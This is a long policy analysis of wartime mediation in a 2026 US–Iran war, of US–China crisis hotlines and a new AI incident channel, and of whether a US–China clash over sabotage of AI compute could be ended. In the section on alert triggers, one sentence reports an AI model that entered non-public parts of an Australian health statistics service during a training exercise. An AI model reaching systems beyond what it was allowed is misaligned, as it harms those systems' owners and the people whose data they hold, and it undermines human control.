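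The mediators now helped negotiate terms as well as carrying messages. They persuaded Iran to commit to diluting its highly enriched uranium in return for American promises to allow oil sales and release frozen money. Iran had demanded at least $500 billion in reparations but settled for a plan for $300 billion in investment, although nobody had said who would pay.

Fighting in Lebanon nearly ended the negotiations. On 7 June Israel bombed Beirut, where Iran's ally Hezbollah is based, and Iran fired missiles at Israel. The United States and Iran then resumed attacking each other. On 11 June Qatari mediators who had been negotiating all night in Tehran were stranded in their aircraft on the runway while the strikes continued. Trump announced that he would hit Iran "VERY HARD TONIGHT". Qatar's emir phoned him and asked him to wait because a deal was close, and Trump called off the strikes.

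That call was the closest the mediators in this war came to restraining Washington. Trump had announced an attack, the emir gave him a specific reason to wait, and he cancelled it the same day. But the report of what the emir said comes from a single diplomat, and the threat may have been a bargaining move that Trump was ready to drop. The emir could also offer an agreement that Trump wanted.

Three days later Israel bombed Beirut again. The Qataris, back in Tehran, argued that retaliation would help the deal's opponents, and persuaded Iran not to retaliate. The diplomat said this "got the deal over the line".

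The two governments signed a 14-point memorandum of understanding on 17 June. An American official read it aloud to reporters, and Naharnet's *Full text of US-Iran memorandum of understanding* (2026) reproduces it in full. The United States promised to lift its blockade within 30 days and allow Iranian oil exports. Iran promised its "best efforts" to give commercial ships safe passage, free of charge, for 60 days. During those 60 days, the two sides were to negotiate a final agreement on Iran's nuclear programme and the end of sanctions.

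The memorandum had almost no means of enforcement. It provided for "an executive mechanism" to monitor compliance, which the parties had yet to set up. The UN Security Council was to endorse only the final deal. No outside country promised to punish violations. Pakistan's foreign ministry described the country as a "witness" to the signing, according to Dawn's *War returns to Iran with Israel, US strikes* (2026). The first point ended the war "on all fronts, including in Lebanon", but Israel refused to withdraw its troops from there.

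### The return to war

American and Iranian negotiators met in Switzerland on 21 and 22 June, and the Pakistani and Qatari mediators reported "encouraging progress", according to the Arms Control Association's *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks*. But the vague wording about the strait soon caused trouble. ABC News' *How the US-Iran ceasefire and MOU broke down* (2026) describes a familiar sequence in which Iran hit commercial ships, the United States carried out limited strikes, and Iran attacked American allies in the Gulf. In early July the Americans struck on two consecutive nights rather than one. On 8 July Trump declared the ceasefire "over", and that night American forces hit 90 targets.

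The bombing continued even though the mediation channel was open. By mid-July the blockade was back in force, and Trump was threatening to bomb power plants and bridges. The mediated talks had not formally ended, according to Naharnet's *US reports 'wave of strikes' on Iran as war returns* (2026). On 21 July, the tenth straight day of attacks, Iran's interior minister was in Pakistan for meetings with Sharif and Munir, according to the Associated Press' *Attacks between US and Iran across Mideast overshadow efforts to keep diplomacy* (2026).

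The United States paused its air strikes on Iran on 24 July, after 13 nights. Diplomatic sources told Iqbal (2026), in *Lull in Iran, US fighting 'achieved by fresh round of diplomacy'*, that Pakistan and other mediators had played a significant part. The American ambassador to the UN also said that Trump was giving talks "some space". But Iqbal also cites American press reports that the top American military officer had warned that Patriot air-defence missiles were running low, and that the regional commander thought the bombing had reached the limits of its usefulness. Those reports explain the timing better, since the mediators had been making the same case throughout the campaign. The pause lasted six days (Lucas 2026, *US War on Iran, Day 154*).

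In September Iran used mediators to offer a faster version of the June deal. Iran would reopen the strait and resume nuclear talks within seven days if Washington lifted the blockade, waived oil sanctions and observed a ceasefire that included Lebanon, Anna and Madhani (2026) report in *Iran proposes a deal to reopen the Strait of Hormuz*. Nothing came of the offer before the American midterm elections in November. After his party lost heavily, Trump told Vance, who had led the negotiations, that the administration did not need a deal, according to the Associated Press's *Vance and Rubio meet with Qatari PM as uncertainty mounts* (2026).

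In early December the blockade continued and the two sides occasionally exchanged fire, but sustained bombing had not resumed. Qatar had drafted another interim agreement. According to Xinhua's *美国与斡旋方协调沟通 美伊谈判现转机？* (2026), the United States would lift the blockade and release some Iranian assets, and Iran would admit international inspectors to its bombed nuclear sites and then reopen the strait. On 4 December Sharif was in Tehran, again offering to host talks. Ravid (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that day that no direct talks were planned, because Iran wanted Washington to lift sanctions and the blockade first. American officials said they would not make concessions just to get a meeting.

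### What the mediators could not do

The mediators in the Iran war were good at relaying messages and providing political cover, and they drafted terms that the two sides had failed to reach alone. They also supplied some information, mainly about what each government might accept. They seem to have had more influence over Iran than over the United States. Qatar talked Tehran out of retaliating on 14 June, and China's support for the Pakistani plan gave Iran an economic reason to listen. Trump listened to the mediators in April and June because he wanted a way out, but for most of July he no longer wanted one and ignored them.

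The mediators were weakest at guaranteeing that the parties would keep their promises. In 2002 the United States could get Musharraf to repeat a promise when he wavered. Neither Pakistan nor Qatar could do that with Trump, or make him wait for a monitoring body before he responded to an attack on a ship. Iran also broke its side of the bargain by attacking shipping, so the failure to restrain Washington was only part of the problem. A trusted monitor might have quickly established who had done what in the strait, but it would not have settled who had the right to control the traffic.

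The Iran war is an imperfect guide to a clash between the United States and China. Iran has no nuclear weapons and was far weaker than the United States, so Washington could resume bombing at little risk to Americans at home. War with China could put American cities in danger, which would give a president stronger reasons to stop, with or without a mediator. Israel also fought Iran, with its own aims, and twice disrupted the negotiations by bombing Beirut.

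Other differences make the Iran war look easier to mediate than a US–China clash. Several Gulf states were close to Washington and desperate for the fighting to end, and China could press Iran. It is hard to name a country that could press China in the same way. The 1962 Cuban missile crisis is closer to a US–China clash in its balance of power and danger of nuclear war. Both leaders accepted an outsider's help within days but settled the hardest terms between themselves.

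### Possible mediators between the United States and China

A mediator between Washington and Beijing would need access to both leaderships, and each would have to trust what the mediator said. Leverage over both would help, but few candidates have any. The ratings below are rough judgements about a crisis lasting days or weeks.

| Candidate | Access | Trust | Leverage | Most useful for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
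| Pakistan | Good in both capitals | High in Beijing, uncertain in Washington | Very little | Carrying private messages |
| Singapore | Good in both capitals | Fair in both | Very little | Hosting quiet talks |
| Qatar | Very good in Washington, limited in Beijing | Fair in both | Little | Drafting terms |
| Switzerland | Good in both capitals | Fairly high in both | Very little | Hosting talks, carrying letters |
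| UN secretary-general | Assured in both | Fair in both | None | A public appeal that both can accept |
| Russia | Very good in Beijing, uneven in Washington | High in Beijing, low in Washington | Some over China | Warning Beijing |
| European Union | Good in both capitals | Weakened in both | Some over both, but slow | Economic pressure in a long crisis |

Pakistan has been a go-between for the United States before. In 1970 and 1971 its president, Yahya Khan, carried messages between President Richard Nixon and the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai. In July 1971 Nixon's adviser Henry Kissinger pretended to fall ill during a visit to Pakistan and flew secretly to Beijing. The channel worked because both governments already wanted contact, and there was no fighting to stop. But Nixon also avoided condemning the Pakistani army's mass killings in what is now Bangladesh, partly to protect the channel.

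Pakistan is now too close to Beijing to be a neutral go-between. Kurlantzick puts its debt to China at nearly $70 billion, and it buys most of its imported weapons there. By Kydd's argument, Beijing could find Pakistan's warnings more believable because of these ties. But American officials would have to assume that China might learn whatever they told Pakistan. Pakistan's access to Washington also depends heavily on Trump's liking for Munir, which another president may not share.

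Singapore hosts an annual security conference where American and Chinese defence ministers have often met. It also hosted a meeting between the leaders of China and Taiwan in 2015 and Trump's first summit with Kim Jong Un in 2018. But American warships and aircraft use its bases, and both great powers could hurt its trade. Qatar stopped mediating when it came under fire, and Singapore might have to do the same if a war broke out nearby in the western Pacific.

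Qatar has the most recent mediation experience, and Trump takes its leader's calls. But its relationship with China rests mainly on gas sales, and it hosts the largest American base in the Middle East, so Beijing has less reason to confide in it. Switzerland has represented American interests in Tehran for decades, and it hosted US–China trade talks in Geneva in May 2025. It could provide a venue and discreetly pass messages at short notice. Neither country could punish Washington or Beijing for refusing.

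The UN secretary-general could, as Thant did, publicly ask both sides for the same short pause. Neither side would have to invite the request, and either could privately suggest its wording. But the United States or China could veto any Security Council action to enforce the appeal. The Iran war is also discouraging. Aamer, though he defended the UN, said that events had "pushed" multilateral diplomacy "into the background" and left regional powers to step forward. António Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, so the next crisis will probably be handled by a successor with little experience of either leadership.

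Russia might be the mediator Beijing would be most likely to believe when the news is bad, much as its envoy Chernomyrdin was for Belgrade in 1999. Russia is China's close partner, and its energy exports give it a little influence. But it might gain from a long struggle between the United States, its main adversary, and China, its stronger neighbour, and few American officials would trust it to report China's position accurately.

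The European Union is a leading trading partner of both countries and has more economic weight than any other candidate. Most of its members are American allies, which makes it look less neutral to Beijing, and its trade disputes with Trump have weakened its standing in Washington. Its foreign policy decisions usually need the agreement of all 27 members, so sanctions could come after the fighting had ended. Only the few outside governments that control parts of the chip supply chain could quickly threaten both powers with a serious loss.

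China might also reject any formal mediator, because it regards Taiwan, where the most advanced AI chips are made, as an internal matter. But it could accept help from a discreet intermediary and deny it afterwards, as India has done. Switzerland or Singapore would therefore suit this role better than a mediator that wants public credit.

Several intermediaries could share the work, with Pakistan or Russia talking to Beijing and a country closer to Washington talking to the Americans. The Iran war shows the risk that intermediaries will deliver inconsistent messages. Qatar was speaking mostly to Iran's civilian leaders and the UAE to the Revolutionary Guards. Ravid reported that Vance brought Qatari and Emirati officials to the White House on 3 December to make sure they were giving the Iranians the same message.

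## What can the United States and China use instead of a mediator?

Without a mediator, the United States and China would have to talk to each other. Direct talks helped calm the Soviet–Chinese border fighting of 1969 and got an American aircrew out of China in 2001. But in both cases the Chinese government was slow to talk, and in 2023 it turned down a call from the American defence secretary. In September 2026 the two countries agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, but by early December there was no public sign that it was working.

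### The border fighting of 1969

On 2 March 1969 Chinese soldiers ambushed Soviet border guards on an island in the Ussuri River that both countries claimed. About 30 Soviet soldiers died. Both countries had nuclear weapons, though the Soviet arsenal was far larger. They fought over the island again on 15 March, and this time the Soviets used tanks and rocket artillery.

On 21 March the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, tried to telephone China's leaders on a line left over from the countries' years as allies. The Chinese operator refused to connect him. The next day Beijing replied that, given the state of relations, the telephone was unsuitable and Moscow should use diplomatic channels. By Chinese accounts, Mao Zedong had already told his commanders to stop fighting over the island. If those accounts are right, taking the call would have been the quickest way to reassure Moscow.

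Clashes continued into the summer. In August a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react if the Soviet Union attacked China's nuclear sites. American officials leaked that the Soviets were asking such questions and said publicly that a war would concern them, but they did not mediate. The United States had no diplomatic relations with China and little leverage over either side.

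The death of the Vietnamese leader Ho Chi Minh on 2 September gave the rivals a chance to talk. Kosygin went to Hanoi to pay his respects and asked to stop in Beijing on the way home. China's agreement reached him when he was already in Soviet Central Asia, and he had to turn back. On 11 September he and Zhou Enlai, China's premier, talked for more than three hours at Beijing's airport. They reached an oral understanding to leave the border as it was, keep their forces apart in disputed areas and reopen negotiations.

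No battle as large as the March fighting followed. Soviet threats may have contributed as much as the conversation did, since they gave China a reason to receive Kosygin. The meeting did not convince China that it was safe. In October, Chinese leaders left Beijing and put their forces on alert because they feared that Moscow would use the arrival of its negotiators as cover for a surprise attack. The two countries did not sign a treaty covering most of the eastern border until 1991.

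### The spy plane and the letter

On 1 April 2001 an American EP-3 surveillance aircraft and a Chinese fighter collided over the South China Sea, about 110 km from Hainan Island. The Chinese pilot, Wang Wei, died. The damaged American aircraft landed without permission at a military airfield on Hainan, and China detained its 24 crew members for 11 days. About 12 hours passed before a senior Chinese official met the American ambassador, Joseph Prueher, and American diplomats could not see the crew until 3 April.

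China demanded an apology. The United States replied that its aircraft had been in international airspace and that the fighter had caused the collision. Prueher and the Chinese foreign ministry worked through several drafts of a letter, which he delivered on 11 April. He asked the foreign minister to tell the Chinese people and Wang's family that "we are very sorry for their loss". He also wrote that the Americans were "very sorry" that their aircraft had entered China's airspace and landed without verbal clearance. He did not apologise for the surveillance flight or accept blame for the collision.

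Each government could therefore describe the letter in its own way. Colin Powell, the secretary of state, said the United States had nothing to apologise for. China officially translated "very sorry" as *shenbiao qianyi*, a formal phrase that Chinese readers would take as a deep apology. Prueher and the foreign ministry created political cover without a mediator by agreeing on words that meant different things in English and Chinese.

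Both governments also had good reasons to settle. China was about to join the World Trade Organization, and President George W. Bush did not want a hostage crisis in his first months in office. Because nobody was shooting, the two sides could spend days on drafting, which they could not have done during an exchange of missiles.

### The call China declined in 2023

In late January and early February 2023, a Chinese high-altitude balloon drifted across the United States. The American government said it was spying, while China said it was a civilian airship blown off course. On 4 February, just after an American fighter shot it down off South Carolina, the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, asked for a secure call with his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe. China declined, and its defence ministry later said the Americans had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

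Diplomats kept talking even though Secretary of State Antony Blinken postponed a trip to Beijing over the balloon. He met China's top diplomat, Wang Yi, in Munich two weeks later. China seems to have withheld military contact as a protest, which was fairly safe because neither side thought the other was about to attack.

### The existing hotlines

International Crisis Group's *Risky Competition* (2022) lists the presidential and defence hotlines among several arrangements that have helped stabilise US–China relations. The hotlines have worked unevenly in crises.

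| Line | Agreed | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Presidents | 1998 | Jiang Zemin did not speak to Bill Clinton for almost a week after American aircraft bombed China's embassy in Belgrade in May 1999 |
| Defence ministries | 2008 | Helped to calm a war scare in autumn 2020; China declined Austin's call in 2023 |
| Theatre commanders | November 2023 | First call in September 2024, when there was no crisis |
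| AI incidents | September 2026 | No reported use |

The war scare of 2020 is the best evidence that these lines are useful. Beijing misread several American actions as signs of a planned attack on Chinese outposts in the South China Sea. According to International Crisis Group, American officials used defence channels to tell China that no attack was planned or under way. General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, later testified that he had told his Chinese counterpart the same thing. The lines worked even though the two defence ministers had no contact between August 2020 and April 2022.

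Chinese officials may not answer a call in a crisis because they are not allowed to. International Crisis Group notes that the leadership tightly controls all exchanges with the United States, and doubts that more lines of communication would help much. Quincy Institute's *Preventing and Managing a US-China Crisis*, a manual for American officials, draws on more than 15 years of simulations with Chinese participants. It explains that the top leaders first need to agree on a position, but military and civilian agencies report to them separately. Junior officers also delay bad news, especially if they may be to blame. Xi Jinping's purges have given subordinates another reason not to propose concessions.

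China may also stay silent on purpose. Some Chinese military thinkers argue that keeping Washington uncertain helps deter it. Michael Swaine, who led the American side of those simulations, says Chinese officers suspect the United States of wanting crisis hotlines so it can continue its military activities near China at less risk. This is the moral hazard argument applied to hotlines instead of mediators. Swaine writes in *How to Stop the United States and China from Sliding into War* (2024) that Chinese officials therefore prefer to discuss preventing crises, by which they mean changing American policy on Taiwan and the South China Sea.

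When China doesn't answer a call, an American official cannot easily tell whether it is slow to respond or refusing to. The Quincy Institute manual advises against assuming that early silence is hostile. Even a call that gets through may have limited influence. Swaine found that Chinese players in simulations treated movements of American forces as the most credible sign of intent and discounted reassuring diplomatic messages.

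### The agreement of September 2026

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 that their governments should hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). They agreed on the incident channel in September, during Xi's state visit to Washington.

*China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, announces a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange in November 2026. The two countries also agreed "to establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". Their militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible", but the ministry gave no date or terms for it.

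The American fact sheet contains nearly the same commitments but uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence" (SI). It announces a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*) and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" (quoted in Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The different names may not matter much, but a channel for "AI incidents" could cover a faulty drone or a deepfake, while "super intelligence" suggests only the most advanced models.

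Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had led the American side in the talks before the summit, said in a speech on 10 November that the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command. The direct channel would let each government alert the other to serious incidents. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that he meant incidents involving a government's own models. The channel would therefore be used mainly to admit accidents rather than to make accusations.

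The first of three open practical questions was who would staff the channel. Fudan University cites a Reuters report that the two countries' trade negotiating teams handle most of the coordination on AI issues. These teams have the advantage of meeting often and knowing each other. But their job is to bargain over tariffs and export controls, so each might suspect the other of using an incident for leverage. For comparison, the nuclear risk reduction centres that Washington and Moscow agreed to open in 1987 have duty officers around the clock.

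The governments had not said what would trigger an alert either. OpenAI has said that in June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, one of its models entered parts of an Australian health statistics service that were not open to the public. The company found no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' records. It is unclear whether Washington would have to report a similar intrusion into a Chinese government network, or how soon. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might involve the detonation of a nuclear weapon and risk nuclear war. That wording left room for judgement, but unlike the AI agreement, it specified a particular kind of event.

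It was also unclear what either government should do after an alert. In September Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from a Chinese state-media account, proposed an agenda for the November talks. The two sides would define what counts as a major risk, then agree on which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information and what the consequences would be for not reporting. The commentary also proposed giving more countries a say. That last proposal had little chance, because Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had already rejected anything that might "drift toward global governance", as Stan reports.

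### Did the November round take place?

It is not publicly known whether the November round took place or whether the channel works. On 17 November, EconoTimes reported that the governments had announced no separate date for the round. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen two days later. Xi called for more communication on AI's security risks and for keeping AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

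In a television interview on 20 November, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The report does not mention a session of the AI dialogue or a functioning channel, though officials may have met without announcing it or discussed AI alongside trade. On 28 November, Udinmwen reported that neither side had explained how the military understanding would work (*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

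### Warnings and accusations

Warning a rival about an accident is very different from asking it whether it has just attacked. A government that reports its own accident may tell the other side something new, and the report is easier to believe because it is embarrassing to make. Kydd's point about bluffing applies when a government asks a rival about a suspected attack, since a guilty rival would deny it as readily as an innocent one. The question may also reveal what the victim has detected.

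An example with invented numbers shows why a prompt warning is more informative than a denial. An AI agent operating from China damages an American government network, and Washington thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the damage was deliberate. It expects China to send a prompt warning after 80 per cent of accidents, and a false one after 20 per cent of attacks, to disguise them as accidents. A warning therefore lowers Washington's estimate of the chance of an attack from 50 to 20 per cent. If China, when asked, would deny an attack after every accident and after 95 per cent of attacks, its denial lowers the estimate only from 50 to 49 per cent.

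Silence is also informative. The table shows how Washington's estimate depends on what it hears and on how often China reports accidents promptly.

| What Washington hears | Chance of an attack if China promptly reports 80% of accidents | Chance of an attack if it promptly reports 30% |
|---|---|---|
| A prompt warning | 20% | 40% |
| No warning | 80% | 53% |
| A denial, taken by itself | 49% | 49% |

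If both sides expect prompt warnings, a missing one looks like a sign of guilt, even though Chinese officials may need many hours to get permission to speak. If Washington believed the 80 per cent figure but the true figure was 30, it would read ordinary delay as strong evidence of an attack. An unreliable warning channel could be worse than none. The two governments would do better to promise a brief first notice that a duty officer could send without the leadership's approval, even if the officer could say only that something had gone wrong and that an explanation would follow.

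According to EconoTimes's summary of his article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Christopher LaRoche warns that the two countries lack shared criteria for when to give notice and how to respond, so one of them might mistake a technical failure for an attack. Bessent's remarks show how easily suspicion could arise. In the same interview in which he praised the Shenzhen understanding, he said that "dangerous" Chinese AI models were being used in cyberattacks.

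### Which functions direct contact can replace

Relaying messages is the easiest of a mediator's five functions to replace, as long as each side answers the other's calls. India and Pakistan agreed to their 2025 ceasefire over a military hotline, although Rubio had already told each side that the other was willing to stop fighting.

Direct contact can also provide information, but it is more reliable about accidents than about intentions. In 2020 China feared a US attack and had to decide whether to believe a US reassurance that none was coming. The reassurance proved true, but China could not check it at the time.

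Rivals can give each other political cover, though they have to agree on the wording with an opponent they have been denouncing. Prueher's letter provided cover through translation, and Kennedy and Khrushchev provided it by keeping part of their bargain secret. Both methods require negotiators who understand the other side's domestic politics, and both would be harder to use in a crisis that the two publics were following minute by minute.

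A phone line adds no leverage. Washington and Beijing can already threaten or reward each other, and more threats may make a crisis worse. A line also cannot guarantee that either side will keep to agreed terms. Zhou and Kosygin exchanged promises in person, and a month later China was preparing for a Soviet attack. Each side can verify some promises itself, such as a promise to withdraw ships, but satellites cannot show whether a rival has shut down an AI model.

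Swaine proposes that trusted former officials from both countries could do some of a mediator's work by privately testing ideas that neither government wanted to be seen proposing. Officials on both sides told him that such contacts had been critical in past crises. He also suggests a shared glossary of crisis terms, agreed rules on what to disclose after an incident, and regular exercises for leaders up to the two presidents. Each government would also learn from the exercises how long the other normally takes to answer.

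## Could a US–China clash over AI compute be stopped in the same way?

A US–China clash over AI compute probably couldn't be stopped in the same way. In 1999 Washington could press Pakistan to withdraw, and in 2025 it could tell each side that the other was ready to stop. If the United States and China attacked each other's AI projects, outsiders could still carry messages and help leaders save face. But nobody could press both governments hard, and a truce might require inspections that neither would accept. The two might still stop on their own, because both fear nuclear war and both need trade.

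### Why a state might sabotage a rival's AI project

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) sets out the reasoning behind Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Superintelligence is AI that is vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state whose rival is close to building it fears that the rival might use it to dominate everyone else, or might lose control of it and endanger everyone. Either fear gives the state a reason to stop the project before it succeeds.

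The possible responses start with spying and covert interference in the training of AI models, then escalate to open cyberattacks and then to physical attacks on data centres or their power supply. In an extreme case, a state might threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think the prospect of such attacks would discourage any state from bidding for dominance.

Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas under MAIM a state threatens to act before its rival's project is complete. In September 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja compared this to American efforts to halt Iran's nuclear programme. Within six months the United States and Israel were at war with Iran, so the comparison now also shows how pre-emption can lead to a wider war.

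Hendrycks and colleagues propose several ways to limit escalation. Governments would explain in advance how their responses would escalate, so that a rival did not mistake a warning for the start of a war. They would develop cyberattacks that could disable a project, leaving less reason to use missiles. They would build data centres far from cities, so that an attack killed fewer people, and use inspections to tell dangerous projects from ordinary commercial services. The most ambitious proposal is a joint off-switch that could halt a project without an attack.

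These measures are meant to prevent a clash or keep it small. Hendrycks and colleagues do not explain how to end one. They propose no ceasefire terms or mediator, and do not say who would check that attacks had stopped. Inspections and off-switches could help enforce a truce, but only if the rivals had set them up beforehand.

Delaney fills part of this gap. He reasons that if China were worried enough to sabotage American projects, it would probably also accept limits on its own, so the two countries could agree to slow down together. He gives about a 70 per cent chance that China would expect a lone American superintelligence to disempower it. If China did expect this, he sees a 60 per cent chance that it would use sabotage to delay American AI by at least six months, and if that happened, a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25 per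 cent chance that all three happen. The same figures imply a 17 per cent chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China sabotages American AI and the United States does not back down, which is when a mediator would matter most.

### Observation, escalation and attribution

Critics doubt that either country can see the other's progress clearly enough for MAIM to work. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold points out that governments can count chips and data centres but may miss a better algorithm. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American policymakers with its R1 model, which had needed much less computing infrastructure than leading American models.

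Arnold describes two mistakes Washington could make. It might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, conclude that China is trying to build superintelligence, and attack. Or it might overlook a real breakthrough. If both governments fear being too late, each has a reason to strike early and to expect the other to do the same. Closer spying could reduce these errors, but a spy who can measure a rival's progress can often steal its work too.

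Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race to superintelligence creates these dangers, with or without MAIM. They also expect a clear warning sign, an "intelligence recursion" in which a huge fleet of AI systems designs the next generation without human involvement. They write that most projections put months or years between that point and superintelligence, which would leave time to respond.

Bad intelligence would be dangerous even without MAIM, but governments that had promised to act on intelligence would make more harmful mistakes. The warning sign may also be unclear. Delaney notes that a country could automate its AI research gradually, leaving its rival no obvious moment to intervene.

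The argument over escalation is harder to settle. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point out that American nuclear policy in 2018 allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China might therefore be too afraid to carry out its threat, in which case MAIM would not deter anyone. If China did carry it out, the attack could start a much larger war.

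Mazarr adds in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. He and two colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, had earlier warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tests the proposal against standard conditions for deterrence, such as a clearly communicated red line and a credible threat, and finds that it falls short.

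Hendrycks and Khoja answer that vague threats can work. Nobody has taken down the American power grid with a cyberattack, although Washington has never said exactly how it would respond. They add that a rival determined to keep racing would have to spend heavily on protecting its projects, which would slow it down. They also argue that MAIM does not need attribution, meaning proof of who carried out an attack, because a company that expects sabotage may hold back even if it would never find out who was responsible.

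This last reply may be right about deterrence, since a government can fear a saboteur it has not identified. But it does not help to end a clash, because the government cannot negotiate a truce with an unknown party.

Other RAND researchers would rather make sabotage less useful. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects and back these promises with stronger protection at home. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also want a more resilient AI sector. If an attack caused only a short delay, the victim would be under less pressure to hit back immediately, and diplomats would have more time.

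### The attacks on Gulf data centres

Data centres have already come under military attack. On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, Iranian drones damaged three sites belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division. According to AWS statements reported by Fortune (2026), drones struck two sites in the United Arab Emirates, and another drone landed close enough to a third site, in Bahrain, to damage it. The strikes damaged buildings and cut power, and water from firefighting caused further damage.

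Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports that the strikes took two of the three zones in Amazon's UAE region offline, and that Iran confirmed targeting the company. The Uptime Institute, which sets standards for data centres, called the strikes the first confirmed military attack on a very large cloud provider. Amazon expected a "prolonged" recovery, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Amazon cloud unit's data centers in UAE, Bahrain damaged in drone strikes* (2026), and urged customers to move critical work out of the region, according to Fox Business' *Amazon data centers damaged by drone strikes in the Middle East*. *Drones Hit Persian Gulf Data Centers* reports that Iran then threatened data centres throughout the region.

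*Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) quotes analysts who saw the strikes as a sign of a new kind of war in which AI matters strategically. The strikes show that a government at war will treat a private company's computers as a target. But they are weak evidence for MAIM, because Iran was retaliating for an attack already under way, not trying to stop Amazon from building superintelligence. Iran also admitted responsibility, so nobody had to work out who had done it.

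The strikes also affected countries that were trying to stay out of the war. The damaged buildings were in the UAE and Bahrain, and customers elsewhere relied on them. If China threatened American-owned data centres abroad, the host governments would have a strong reason to mediate, but they might be under attack themselves.

### A hypothetical clash in four steps

Suppose an American AI company's largest training run keeps failing, and its engineers find signs of an intrusion. American intelligence thinks China is probably responsible, but it could also be Russia. Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage AI projects, since it cannot otherwise compete. Or a software fault could have caused the failures, and the intrusion could be an unrelated crime.

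At this point Washington mainly needs information. It could ask Beijing through the AI incident channel, if the channel is working by then, but it would learn little from a denial. A close ally with its own intelligence services, such as Britain, could be more useful. Kydd's argument about biased mediators implies that Washington should believe a British finding that China was innocent, because Britain has no wish to protect China.

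Even Britain might not reach a firm conclusion. Wildeford and Delaney warn that advanced AI could imitate another country's coding style and communication patterns. The Americans may also withhold their best evidence from any investigator they do not fully trust, because sharing it would reveal what they can detect.

Next, the story leaks and the president publicly accuses China, which denies everything. Both leaders now need political cover, which the secrecy of the original act makes hard to provide. At Kargil, Pakistan denied that its soldiers were across the Line of Control, but India could still watch them leave. If China ended a secret cyber campaign, the Americans couldn't tell whether the intruders had left or had just become better at hiding. If China were innocent, it would have nothing to end. In either case, the president would have no visible concession to show the public.

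A promise about future behaviour could avoid this problem. In September 2015, after the United States threatened sanctions over Chinese hacking, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the online theft of trade secrets for commercial gain. The two governments reached this agreement without a mediator, and China admitted nothing. Security companies saw fewer Chinese intrusions for a while, although by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the promise. In a clash over AI compute, a country such as Switzerland could suggest similar wording about AI projects and let both governments present it as a new rule rather than a confession.

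Suppose instead that the talks fail, and the United States disables a Chinese computing centre for several days and announces its responsibility. Washington means this as a single, proportionate reply, but Beijing may think it is the start of a campaign to hold back Chinese AI, especially if the original accusation was false.

Someone now has to tell Beijing that the American reprisal is over. Singapore or Pakistan could pass on the message if China was not answering American calls, but neither could guarantee that it was true. In May 2025 India said from the first night that its aims were limited, but the fighting still grew for three more days. Beijing would probably trust what American forces did next more than any message.

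The reprisal might not restore deterrence either. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Karl Mueller writes that a state losing the AI race might be happy to give up a rook to take its opponent's queen. If China had delayed the leading American project and lost only a minor computing centre in return, it would have gained from the exchange. Washington would then be tempted to hit something more valuable, perhaps outside the AI sector.

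China then warns that it will strike an American data centre if there is another attack. Preventing that strike may require pressure on both governments, and no outsider has enough leverage to apply it. The UN secretary-general could still help both save face by publicly asking them to pause. China could tell its public that the warning had worked, and the United States could say that China had backed down.

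That off-ramp would be much harder to use after a missile strike. Mueller notes that nobody could bomb American AI facilities anonymously, so there would be little room for a vague formula. American commanders might also be unable to tell whether an approaching long-range missile carried a nuclear warhead. A mediator would therefore be most useful before any physical attack, while the facts were still in dispute.

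### What a truce would have to settle

The simplest truce would ban attacks on AI projects but let both countries keep training models. This is close to the mutual promises that Mazarr proposes. It would preserve the leader's advantage and would not require inspections of training runs. But neither side could confirm that secret attacks had stopped, and if China had attacked because it feared American superintelligence, it would still have that fear.

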